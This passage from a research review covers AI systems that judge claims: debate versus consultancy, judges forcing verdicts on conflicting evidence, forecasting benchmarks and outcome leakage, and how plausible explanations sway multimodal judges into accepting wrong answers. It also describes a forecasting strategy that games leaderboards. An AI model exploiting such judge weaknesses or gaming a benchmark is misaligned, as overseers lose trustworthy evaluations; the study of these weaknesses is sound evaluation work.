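Consultancy also made human judges' confidence less reliable. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always stating 50% confidence scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

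The AI judges did about as well as the people. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%. Qwen's accuracy was 19 points lower after consultancy. Both models are old, and neither was judging without evidence, because the arguments quoted some.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, using that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy after debates rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% when they did not. It isn't clear why imitating a person, often a sceptic, should help. The personas didn't make GPT-4o's verdicts more like those of the people it imitated. After debates, the verdicts matched 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. The personas may not explain the whole improvement, because the prompts differed in other ways too. At least in consultancy,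 the persona judge, unlike the ordinary one, was told to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address.

The climate part of the experiment used 184 claims and only AI judges. On both subjects, a consultant with the right answer raised the judges' accuracy, and one with the wrong answer sharply lowered it. Debate gave steadier results, though GPT-4o's verdicts in debates depended on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge could reach about 80% accuracy by accepting every claim. The benefits of debate may not carry over to other subjects.

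### When the evidence points both ways

All of those claims had "true" or "false" as the right answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examined what judges do when neither is right. Each judge received a claim and the evidence that human annotators had collected for it. It could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or conflicted. Xu used 285 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, on politics and other subjects as well as science. The annotators had labelled 150 of them as conflicting. When a judge answers that the evidence supports or refutes one of those 150, Xu calls it a cherry-pick override.

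The instructions strongly encouraged the "conflicting" answer. They listed four situations that called for it, included a rule against reducing a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". Xu then repeated the test with neutral instructions that only named and briefly described the four answers. In a third version, the judges had the detailed instructions but had to list the evidence for and against the claim before answering.

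| Judge (share of conflicting claims on which it picked a side) | Detailed instructions | Neutral instructions | Detailed, after listing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

With detailed instructions, all the judges except gpt-oss-120b answered "conflicting" on more than 60% of the conflicting claims. With neutral instructions, which are probably closer to what most users would write, every judge picked a side on most of them. Xu turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so judges that reason before answering might do better.

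The judges often saw the conflict. In a fresh session, Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence contained substantial material on both sides, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. They rarely saw conflict where there was none. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they said yes only 8% and 12% of the time. (The other two judges failed a check on whether this question measured recognition reliably.)

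Having the judge list the evidence before its verdict shows the same thing more directly. When GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side, its own list contained evidence against that side in 18 of 27 cases. With the listing step, it made 17 fewer unjustified choices of side but 11 more false reports of conflict. Its rate of wrongly answering "conflicting" when annotators found the evidence one-sided rose from 9% to 20%.

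The experiment does not show why the judges behave this way. Xu offers one possible explanation from Kalai and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that standard training and testing reward confident guesses because admitting uncertainty scores no better than a wrong answer. Xu could not test this, but it fits the finding that the judges also picked a side on some claims with insufficient evidence: GPT-5.6 Terra on 9%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 20% and gpt-oss-120b on 29%. So the judges seem generally reluctant to withhold a verdict, whatever the reason for withholding it.

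Combining judges' verdicts can hide a conflict that one of them detected. An older panel of three models, voting by majority, picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. In 13 of the 27 cases with complete votes, one judge had declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. Screening by confidence didn't help much, because the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it correctly gave a one-sided verdict. A judge's confidence shows how strongly it favors one side, which doesn't reveal how much evidence supports the other.

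One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. According to the evidence, they do not in healthy people, but this finding is qualified for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, which Xu counts as an error. Many fact-checkers would probably have given the same answer. The problem may be that the claim is too vague to judge, since the disagreement disappears once the claim specifies which people it is about.

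Xu's own check supports this doubt about the labels. Two reviewers independently examined 20 claims. One thought three of them deserved a "conflicting" verdict and the other thought two did, but they chose different claims. A separate reading found that 9 of the 20 had no definite truth condition, mostly because they gave no date or used an undefined word such as "unfair". The rates in the table therefore measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, and some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. The judges' own lists are better evidence because there the judge contradicted what it had just written.

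A judge without evidence has a harder task than Xu's judges, because it must recall both sides to detect that they conflict. If it recalls only the side repeated more often in its training text, it has no basis for answering "conflicting". It would probably choose one side more often than Xu's judges did, but Xu did not test judges without evidence.

### How a true finding can support a false conclusion

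Some apparent conflicts come from misreading a sound study. Hydroxychloroquine did block the coronavirus in laboratory cells. Concluding from this that "hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19" requires assuming that the drug works in a patient's lungs as it does in a dish, at a dose the patient can survive. That assumption is false, but people who repeat the claim rarely state it. They cite the study, and anyone who checks will find that it exists and reports what they say it reports.

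In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested AI judges on 84 false claims of this sort, each of which cites a real study. Health Feedback, a site where experts review health claims, had explained what was wrong with each one. Ghafoor and colleagues break such an explanation into four parts: the study's setting, what it found, where the claim departs from it, and the name of the fallacy. One common fallacy is hasty generalisation, where a claim applies a result to people or conditions that the study didn't cover. Another is exclusion, where a claim leaves out a finding that would change the conclusion.

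The judges saw either the whole study or the relevant passages, and could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". With a short prompt and the whole study, GPT-5 called the claims incorrect only 33% of the time. A detailed fact-checking prompt raised that to 75%. Qwen3-32B's best result was 77%, and Claude Opus 4.7's was 45%. With the detailed prompt, Claude gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, so asking it again would not have revealed any of its misses.

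These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Ghafoor and colleagues tested no true claims, so a judge that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%, and the detailed prompt may have made GPT-5 harsher without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. A judge can also miss a false claim without accepting it. If it has read only a study of cells in a dish, "not enough information" is a defensible verdict on whether the drug cures people.

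GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's on only 32% of the claims. Much of the rest was still sound, since a judge can find a real flaw that the expert reviewer didn't mention. Of GPT-5's separate lines of argument, 82% either matched an expert's or passed the researchers' checks, which relied partly on GPT-5 and the other two models as graders.

A judge without the study may also recall a well-publicised finding but not the dose, the species or the number of patients, which often show why a false conclusion doesn't follow from the finding. A claim that reports a real result accurately is then likely to seem well supported, even if its conclusion is false.

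### The case for "uncertain"

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets judges answer "uncertain" on 718 specialised claims from biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The claims come from databases that experts maintain, and the correct answer is always "support" or "refute". One claim is that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. Another is that the nucleus niobium-86 has an isomeric state (a long-lived excited state) with a half-life of about 56 seconds.

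The table shows how two models did from memory alone. An asterisk marks the sets from which Ai and colleagues removed claims that a language model could answer without searching.

| Claims (right / wrong / uncertain) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between proteins | 63% / 11% / 26% | 59% / 15% / 26% |
| Molecules that bind to cell receptors | 53% / 22% / 25% | 57% / 22% / 21% |
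| Gene regulation* | 21% / 13% / 66% | 23% / 21% / 56% |
| Planets around other stars* | 7% / 4% / 89% | 46% / 51% / 3% |
| Excited states of nuclei* | 5% / 0% / 95% | 31% / 62% / 7% |

Because the filtering makes low scores on the last three sets almost inevitable, the results show how each model responds when it lacks the answer, rather than how much knowledge of astronomy or nuclear physics it has. Claude declined to answer nearly nine in ten questions about planets, while Gemini answered almost all of them and got about half wrong.

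Ai and colleagues mainly measure the share of all claims judged correctly, which puts Gemini far ahead of Claude on claims about planets, 46% to 7%. If a right verdict instead earned one point, "uncertain" earned nothing and a wrong verdict lost *c* points, Claude would score 7 − 4*c* per 100 claims and Gemini 46 − 51*c*. Claude would come out ahead if *c* were above about 0.83, meaning that a wrong verdict does nearly as much harm as a right one does good. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that a test that scores "uncertain" the same as a wrong verdict encourages developers to build judges like Gemini.

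Most of Gemini's errors on nuclei were rejections of true claims. Only 8 of the 85 claims in that set are false, so even if Gemini got all 8 wrong, it must have rejected about 45 true ones. The filter may have contributed to this pattern, because a model that rejects unfamiliar claims gets the false ones right, and the filter would then have removed those and kept the true ones.

A little evidence can lead a cautious judge to give more wrong answers. When Ai and colleagues gave Claude the summaries of the five papers that best matched each claim about nuclei, its "uncertain" answers fell from 95% to 32%, and its wrong answers rose from 0% to 55%. They found that, in two of the biology sets, judges tended to treat a claim as proven false when they found no support for it in a few summaries. Their system, ProClaim, searches repeatedly and keeps a running record of which papers support or contradict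 the claim. It was right on 52% of the claims about nuclei and wrong on about 12%.

In this experiment, "uncertain" means that the judge doesn't know the answer, not that scientists disagree, since experts had settled every claim in the test. Xu's scheme has separate labels for these cases, "insufficient" and "conflicting". Users need that distinction because a search may supply the answer when the judge lacks knowledge, but will at best turn up both sides when researchers disagree.

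### Who sets the answer, and what happens when it changes

Scoring an AI judge on scientific claims requires choosing an authority whose conclusions count as correct. For the COVID-19 claims, the authority was experts reading journal articles, and for the misused studies it was Health Feedback's reviewers. Someone who distrusts those authorities will see a judge that follows them as biased. A high score won't change that person's mind, because it measures only how well the judge reproduces the authorities' conclusions. In public disputes, those conclusions are usually what the user wants, because the research is far more reliable than the alternatives.

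The rules for building a test matter more where the science is unsettled. In Ai and colleagues' data, a claim about cell receptors counts as supported if the database added it in 2025 with at least two supporting publications. A claim about gene regulation needs at least five papers that agree. These rules are sensible, but they leave out claims on which papers are evenly split. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026) removed unsettled claims outright, dropping 383 of 1,970 clinical claims because they were labeled "inconclusive" and the system had no such answer. Leaving out unsettled claims makes tests easier to score, but a judge's accuracy on those tests is weak evidence of how well it handles scientific disputes.

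Scientific consensus also changes. Many of the false claims in Ai and colleagues' collection were once accepted, or at least published. Astronomers announced planets that later observations ruled out, and physicists reported excited states that turned out not to exist. A closed-book judge's training data may include the announcement but not the correction, which tends to attract less attention. Even if the data includes both, years of papers that treat the old result as true may outweigh a few that withdraw it. This resembles a change of government after the training cutoff, but a scientific result often has no single date on which it stopped being accepted.

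Answer keys go out of date in the same way. If a test still lists a planet as real after its discovery has been withdrawn, it will mark the outdated answer correct and the updated one wrong. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by excluding claims whose truth might change, so their results can't show how judges handle a shifting consensus.

A verdict that names its authority and date is less vulnerable to these problems. "The NASA Exoplanet Archive listed this planet as confirmed in 2025" stays true even if astronomers later withdraw the confirmation, and the reader knows where to look for a newer answer. A closed-book judge can give such a verdict only if it can recall the fact's source and date. Otherwise, its verdict should include a warning that it may be out of date.

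## Predictions about events that have not happened

If someone claims today that a government will fall before June, a judge cannot find a record that shows whether the claim is true, because none exists yet. By contrast, a judge that called a planet real when astronomers had listed it by mistake was already wrong at the time. A judge can still reject a prediction that arithmetic or the calendar already rules out. The result of an election held after the training cutoff does exist, and is only missing from the judge's training data.

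For other predictions, a judge can estimate how likely the event is, check whether the forecast is consistent with the forecaster's other forecasts, and assess the reasoning behind it. *Future-as-Label* (2026) points out that a model grading a forecast before the outcome usually just re-evaluates information the forecaster already had. The grade may reflect the model's own biases, and it contains no information about the outcome.

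### The Brier score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the COVID-19 experiment also used. For a single event, it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster says 70% and an overconfident one says 95%.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens (70% of the time) | Score if it doesn't (30% of the time) | Expected score |
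|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worse expected score. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term, 0.21 here, is the same for every forecast. The second is the penalty for giving a number other than the true chance, here 0.25², or 0.0625. A forecaster therefore does best on average by stating its true belief. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a score with this property, such as the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

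If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a 95% forecast scores better than a 70% forecast whenever the event happens. Someone who sees only one outcome will therefore usually conclude that the overconfident forecaster was better. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the overconfident forecaster still comes out ahead about 15% of the time, but over fifty, this falls to about 2%.

Questions about related events are less useful for judging a forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 who gives two candidates equal odds of winning the next American presidential election. The forecaster picks one and answers every question about politics in 2025 as if that candidate had won. Half the time, those answers all do well together, so this strategy is more likely to top a leaderboard than answering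 with honest probabilities.

### How well models forecast

In live tests, where nobody knows the answers yet, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

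A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. The test found no clear difference in accuracy, but this doesn't show that there is none. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems, and it acknowledges that this grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

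ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasting systems the market's current price for those questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 systems tested by August had scored worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it after correcting for the number of tests.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web and forecast all 104 matches. None beat the market's Brier score, a measure of forecast error. The four models favoured the same result in 92% of matches, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

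The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

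Leading systems in these forecasting tests typically search for news, so their results are weak evidence of how well models judge predictions from memory. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made with and without search, using past events. On 55 questions that opened after GPT-5.4's training cutoff, the model was right 52.7% of the time from memory and 67.3% when it could search articles published before the forecast date.

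### How outcomes leak into backtests

Live tests are slow because researchers must wait for the events to happen. Many therefore use backtests, in which a model predicts an outcome that is already known, as if it were forecasting from an earlier date. A backtest is fair only if the model has no information about the outcome.

Chi and colleagues compared models on 120 of the 345 questions in their benchmark. Answering from memory, GPT-5.4 was right on 69.2% of the 120 questions, but on only 52.7% of those that opened on or after its training cutoff. These figures imply that it was right on about 83% of the questions that opened before the cutoff, and it may have remembered many of those answers.

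A search tool can also reveal the answer, even with a date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 settled Metaculus questions, with searches limited to pages from before each question opened. Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. An AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, identified the leaks, and it gave the same severity score as human reviewers for 76% of a sample of pages.

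One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database from 2017 that its owners had updated with launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war shows that none broke out by 2024.

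El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events from 2025 whose outcomes had leaked into Google results. Its average Brier score was 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Yet its median score without pages was 0.09, so at least half of those forecasts were within 30 percentage points of the outcome. A minority of confident but wrong forecasts must have raised the average.

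The choice of questions can leak answers as well. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. If researchers include the question in a 2025 backtest because its answer is known, a model that knows the test's date can work out that the answer is no, since a yes could not have been known until 2026.

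Even a partial leak can badly distort a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as something that moves a leak-free forecast some fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome, which multiplies the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². If the leak-free forecast is 40% and the event happens, the score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09. That reduction is three quarters of what a full leak would produce.

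The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that a model can do better on earlier events without leakage. They scored five leading models only on events from after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised. Four still did better on the earlier of these events, because models know more about the world as it was near their cutoff. GPT-5.4's high score on the removed *WorldReasoner* questions may partly reflect such legitimate knowledge. A better check is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one that could not have learned the outcomes.

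Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work. In *TEMPO* (2026), models given that instruction still cited share prices from after the date they were supposed to forecast from.

### Checking forecasts against each other

A judge can sometimes tell that two forecasts conflict without knowing the outcome of either. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.60 chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 0.55 chance of not winning. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. A bettor who paid $0.60 and $0.55 for tickets on the two outcomes, with the winning ticket worth $1, would lose $0.15 whatever happened.

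The researchers measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, in a market where each bet moves the price. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *r* the forecast for its opposite, the violation is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

For forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55, which should add up to 1, the violation is about 0.023. A pair fails the check when its violation reaches 0.01, which is roughly the violation for 0.50 and 0.60. The same gap produces a larger violation when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their violation is more than five times as large as for 0.50 and 0.60.

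There are ten checks. One compares forecasts for different wordings of the same question. Another uses conditional probability. For example, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing and a 40% chance of surviving in court if it passes, the chance that it passes and survives must be 20%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They tested most of them with more than one style of prompt. The questions came from prediction sites and news articles and concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers correlated each forecaster's average consistency violation with its later Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

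| Check | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one of two events happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

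The check on an event and its opposite is the easiest to understand, but it did not reliably predict accuracy. On news questions, the forecasters that did worse on it were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Part of that correlation exists because stronger models are better in general. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The correlations for the conditional checks were higher, though with so few forecasters the exact figures could easily change.

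These correlations also describe forecasters rather than individual forecasts, so they may help a user choose between two models, but they don't show which of a model's predictions will fail.

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, because the laws of probability only limit how forecasts relate to one another. A model that assigns 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording. Forecasts of 0.05 for an event and 0.95 for its opposite are consistent even if the event then happens. When two forecasts conflict, the check doesn't show which is wrong. If a model gives 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its opposite, the consistent forecasts that best exploit the inconsistency are about 0.53 and 0.47. This correction makes the first forecast worse if the event happens.

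Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o mini's forecasts in this way. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks they used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with GPT-5.1, which could search for news. Adjusting its forecasts until they were fully consistent improved its Brier score by only 2.8%, and having an untrained language model reconcile them made the score 4% worse. The researchers then trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each set of related forecasts before revising them. That improved the score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. Averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 improved the score by 6.6%, so some of the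 gain could come from having more forecasts to combine.

### Grading the reasoning

A judge might be able to grade a forecast before the outcome is known if the reasoning behind it contains useful information. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 55,463 forecasts with written explanations that people submitted to a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as using statistics from past cases or showing extreme confidence. A statistical model fitted to the outcomes then combined the scores into one grade.

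The grades correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The first figure is low partly because a single outcome depends so much on luck, as in the example of the 70% event. The grades were also more useful for identifying weak forecasts than the best ones, since accuracy rose steeply with the grade in the bottom third and then almost levelled off.

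Human raters did worse than the AI graders. Their scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the AI grades on the same forecasts. The human raters strongly favoured longer explanations, though length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Memorization probably explains little of the result. GPT-4o may have memorized how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, but the correlations were nearly as high, at 0.16 and 0.46, on a separate set of forecasts collected after its training cutoff. The statistical model had also learned from outcomes how much weight to give each pattern, so the judge didn't have to determine what good reasoning looks like.

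Most AI judges of forecast reasoning work without that help, and researchers often validate them by comparing their grades with people's. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an AI judge's average scores on five aspects of reasoning were within half a point of human scores, on a scale with a maximum of 4. This agreement is only modestly reassuring, because the tournament's human raters were poor at picking out accurate forecasts.

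In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.4 predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and AI judges assessed its reasoning. The judges were consistent with themselves but agreed only weakly with trained annotators. A prompt written by experts made GPT-5.4's reasoning more thorough but its predictions no more accurate. Chi and colleagues grade reasoning by whether it identified the events that later proved important, which is a more objective standard but can only be applied in hindsight.

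A judge can also ignore the quality of the reasoning and give its own probability. *rTaste* (2026) tested this with some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. AI research agents designed experiments and registered forecasts of the results. The same model then acted as an outside judge, seeing only the agent's registered plans and the research paper the agent started from. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the agent's, with Brier scores that differed by 0.006, well within the margin of error. The agent's extra reading and searching gave it no measurable advantage.

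Averaging the probabilities of six such judges gave a score of 0.179, compared with 0.192 for the agents and 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such events happened in the other experiments. The judges could clearly predict, to some extent, which experiments would work. But a detailed plan for an AI experiment gives a judge a lot of information, and the same judge might do much worse on a one-line claim about a war or an election.

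No published study appears to have directly measured the false acceptance rate on predictions, by recording which ones a judge calls true and checking the outcomes later. Even the best possible judge would accept some predictions that turn out false. Suppose 500 predictions each have a 70% chance of coming true and another 500 each have a 30% chance. If the judge had to answer "true" or "false", it would do best to accept the first group and reject the second. About 150 of the accepted predictions and 350 of the rejected ones would turn out false, so its false acceptance rate would be 150 out of 500, or 30%. A study would have to compare a judge with the best possible judge's rate on the same predictions rather than with zero, and test predictions presented alone separately from those that come with a persuasive argument.

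## How a confident false argument changes the verdict

Claims often come with something meant to persuade the judge. Suppose someone falsely claims that a stone dropped from 20 metres lands at 14 m/s. They could simply sound sure, which gives the judge no new reason to believe the claim. They could also add a plausible explanation, such as a line of algebra that omits a factor of 2, or make a sustained argument, answering each objection as the judge raises it. Experiments on persuasion often combine these methods, so it matters which of them each experiment changed.

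### An assured tone

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) came closest to changing only the tone. Its judges were five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each judge saw a document and two summaries of it. In most tests the summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was really better. The researchers then rewrote one summary to sound more certain without changing its facts.

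When asked directly which summary was better, the judges chose the more assertive one 4 to 11 percentage points more often than before, depending on the model. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first increased the shift slightly, to 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suspect that an assertive summary scores well on criteria like fluency.

A stricter procedure nearly removed the effect, reducing the shift to between 0 and 2 points. The judges first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. They also correctly called many more of the equivalent pairs ties.

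These judges had the source text and were comparing the quality of summaries, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a confident tone makes a judge accept a falsehood. The models are small, and the study reports no margins of error. Still, the effect of tone looks modest. The procedure that worked best is hard to use in closed-book judging, where there is no source to quote.

### A plausible explanation

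In an October 2026 test, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*) kept the proposed answer the same and varied what accompanied it. They tested 14 multimodal judges, which can take images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then rated the answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" without an answer key. This is not quite closed-book judging, because the image contained the evidence, but the judge had to interpret the image for itself.

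The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered them all and got 96 wrong. The judges saw each answer in several versions:

- with no explanation
- with a plain justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterwards
- with the reasoning it had produced while answering
- with a deliberately persuasive argument, written using one of 41 techniques

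Without an explanation, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers. That rate fell by 12.7 percentage points when the answer came with a plain justification, 13.8 with the model's own reasoning and 12.5 with a persuasive argument. The persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than the plain justifications did. The table shows false acceptance and false rejection rates for some of the judges, calculated from the study's rejection rates.

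| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (no explanation → plain explanation) | Right answers rejected (no explanation → plain explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% → 32.3% | 9.5% → 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.4% → 67.0% | 6.1% → 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% → 72.9% | 9.5% → 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 61.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.3% → 86.5% | 7.1% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2% → 74.0% | 27.4% → 9.5% |
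| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% → 69.8% | 33.3% → 17.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.3% → 89.6% | 19.0% → 4.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 57.6% → 70.3% | 23.3% → 12.6% |

The acceptance rates are high even without explanations, partly because the questions were hard for these judges, which could answer only 52% of them correctly on average. GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote all the wrong answers, also accepted the most of them, presumably because it made the same mistakes again as a judge.

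Adding an explanation had the largest effect on the eight open-weight judges, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six closed models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, explanations did make Luna more lenient on a separate set of questions.

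Two control conditions help show what the judges were responding to. When the explanation was filler that could have accompanied any answer, the judges were slightly less willing to accept answers. When the explanation came from a different question in the same field, the share of right answers they rejected rose by 30.7 percentage points. So the judges noticed when an explanation didn't fit the answer, but they often failed to check whether it fit the image.

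Adding a plausible explanation changed even firm verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", the explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time, and to call it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, since those figures were 10% and 7% when empty filler was added instead.

Deliberate persuasion lowered rejection no further than a plain justification did. Three AI raters scored how rhetorical each text was on a scale from 1 to 5. The 41 techniques averaged between about 1.8 and 3.0, compared with 1.5 for the plain justification. There was zero correlation between how rhetorical a technique was and how much it lowered rejection, and the judges disagreed about which techniques worked best. A rating of 3 is fairly mild, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the texts, so a stronger writer might get more out of persuasion.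 But the experiment establishes that deliberate persuasion isn't necessary, since an honest model that explains its own wrong answer has about the same effect.

### More lenient, or worse at telling right from wrong?

Explanations also made the judges reject fewer right answers, so it isn't obvious that explanations made them worse. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, to separate two possible effects. The theory assumes that a judge accepts an answer if it looks correct enough to pass some threshold. An explanation could lower the threshold, making the judge more lenient, or it could make right and wrong answers look more alike, making the judge worse at telling them apart.

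Let *R* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *F* its false rejection rate. The two quantities are

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*F*)

bar for acceptance: *c* = ½[*z*(*R*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means greater leniency.

Without explanations, the average *R* is 0.424 and the average *F* is 0.233, which gives a *d′* of 0.54 and a *c* of −0.46. With plain explanations, the averages fall to 0.297 and 0.126, which gives a *d′* of 0.61 and a *c* of −0.84. The bar drops a good deal, but discrimination hardly changes. Cai and colleagues found the same when they did the calculation separately for each judge. The bar fell by an average of 0.39 to 0.45, clearly more than chance would explain, while the small change in discrimination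 could easily be due to chance.

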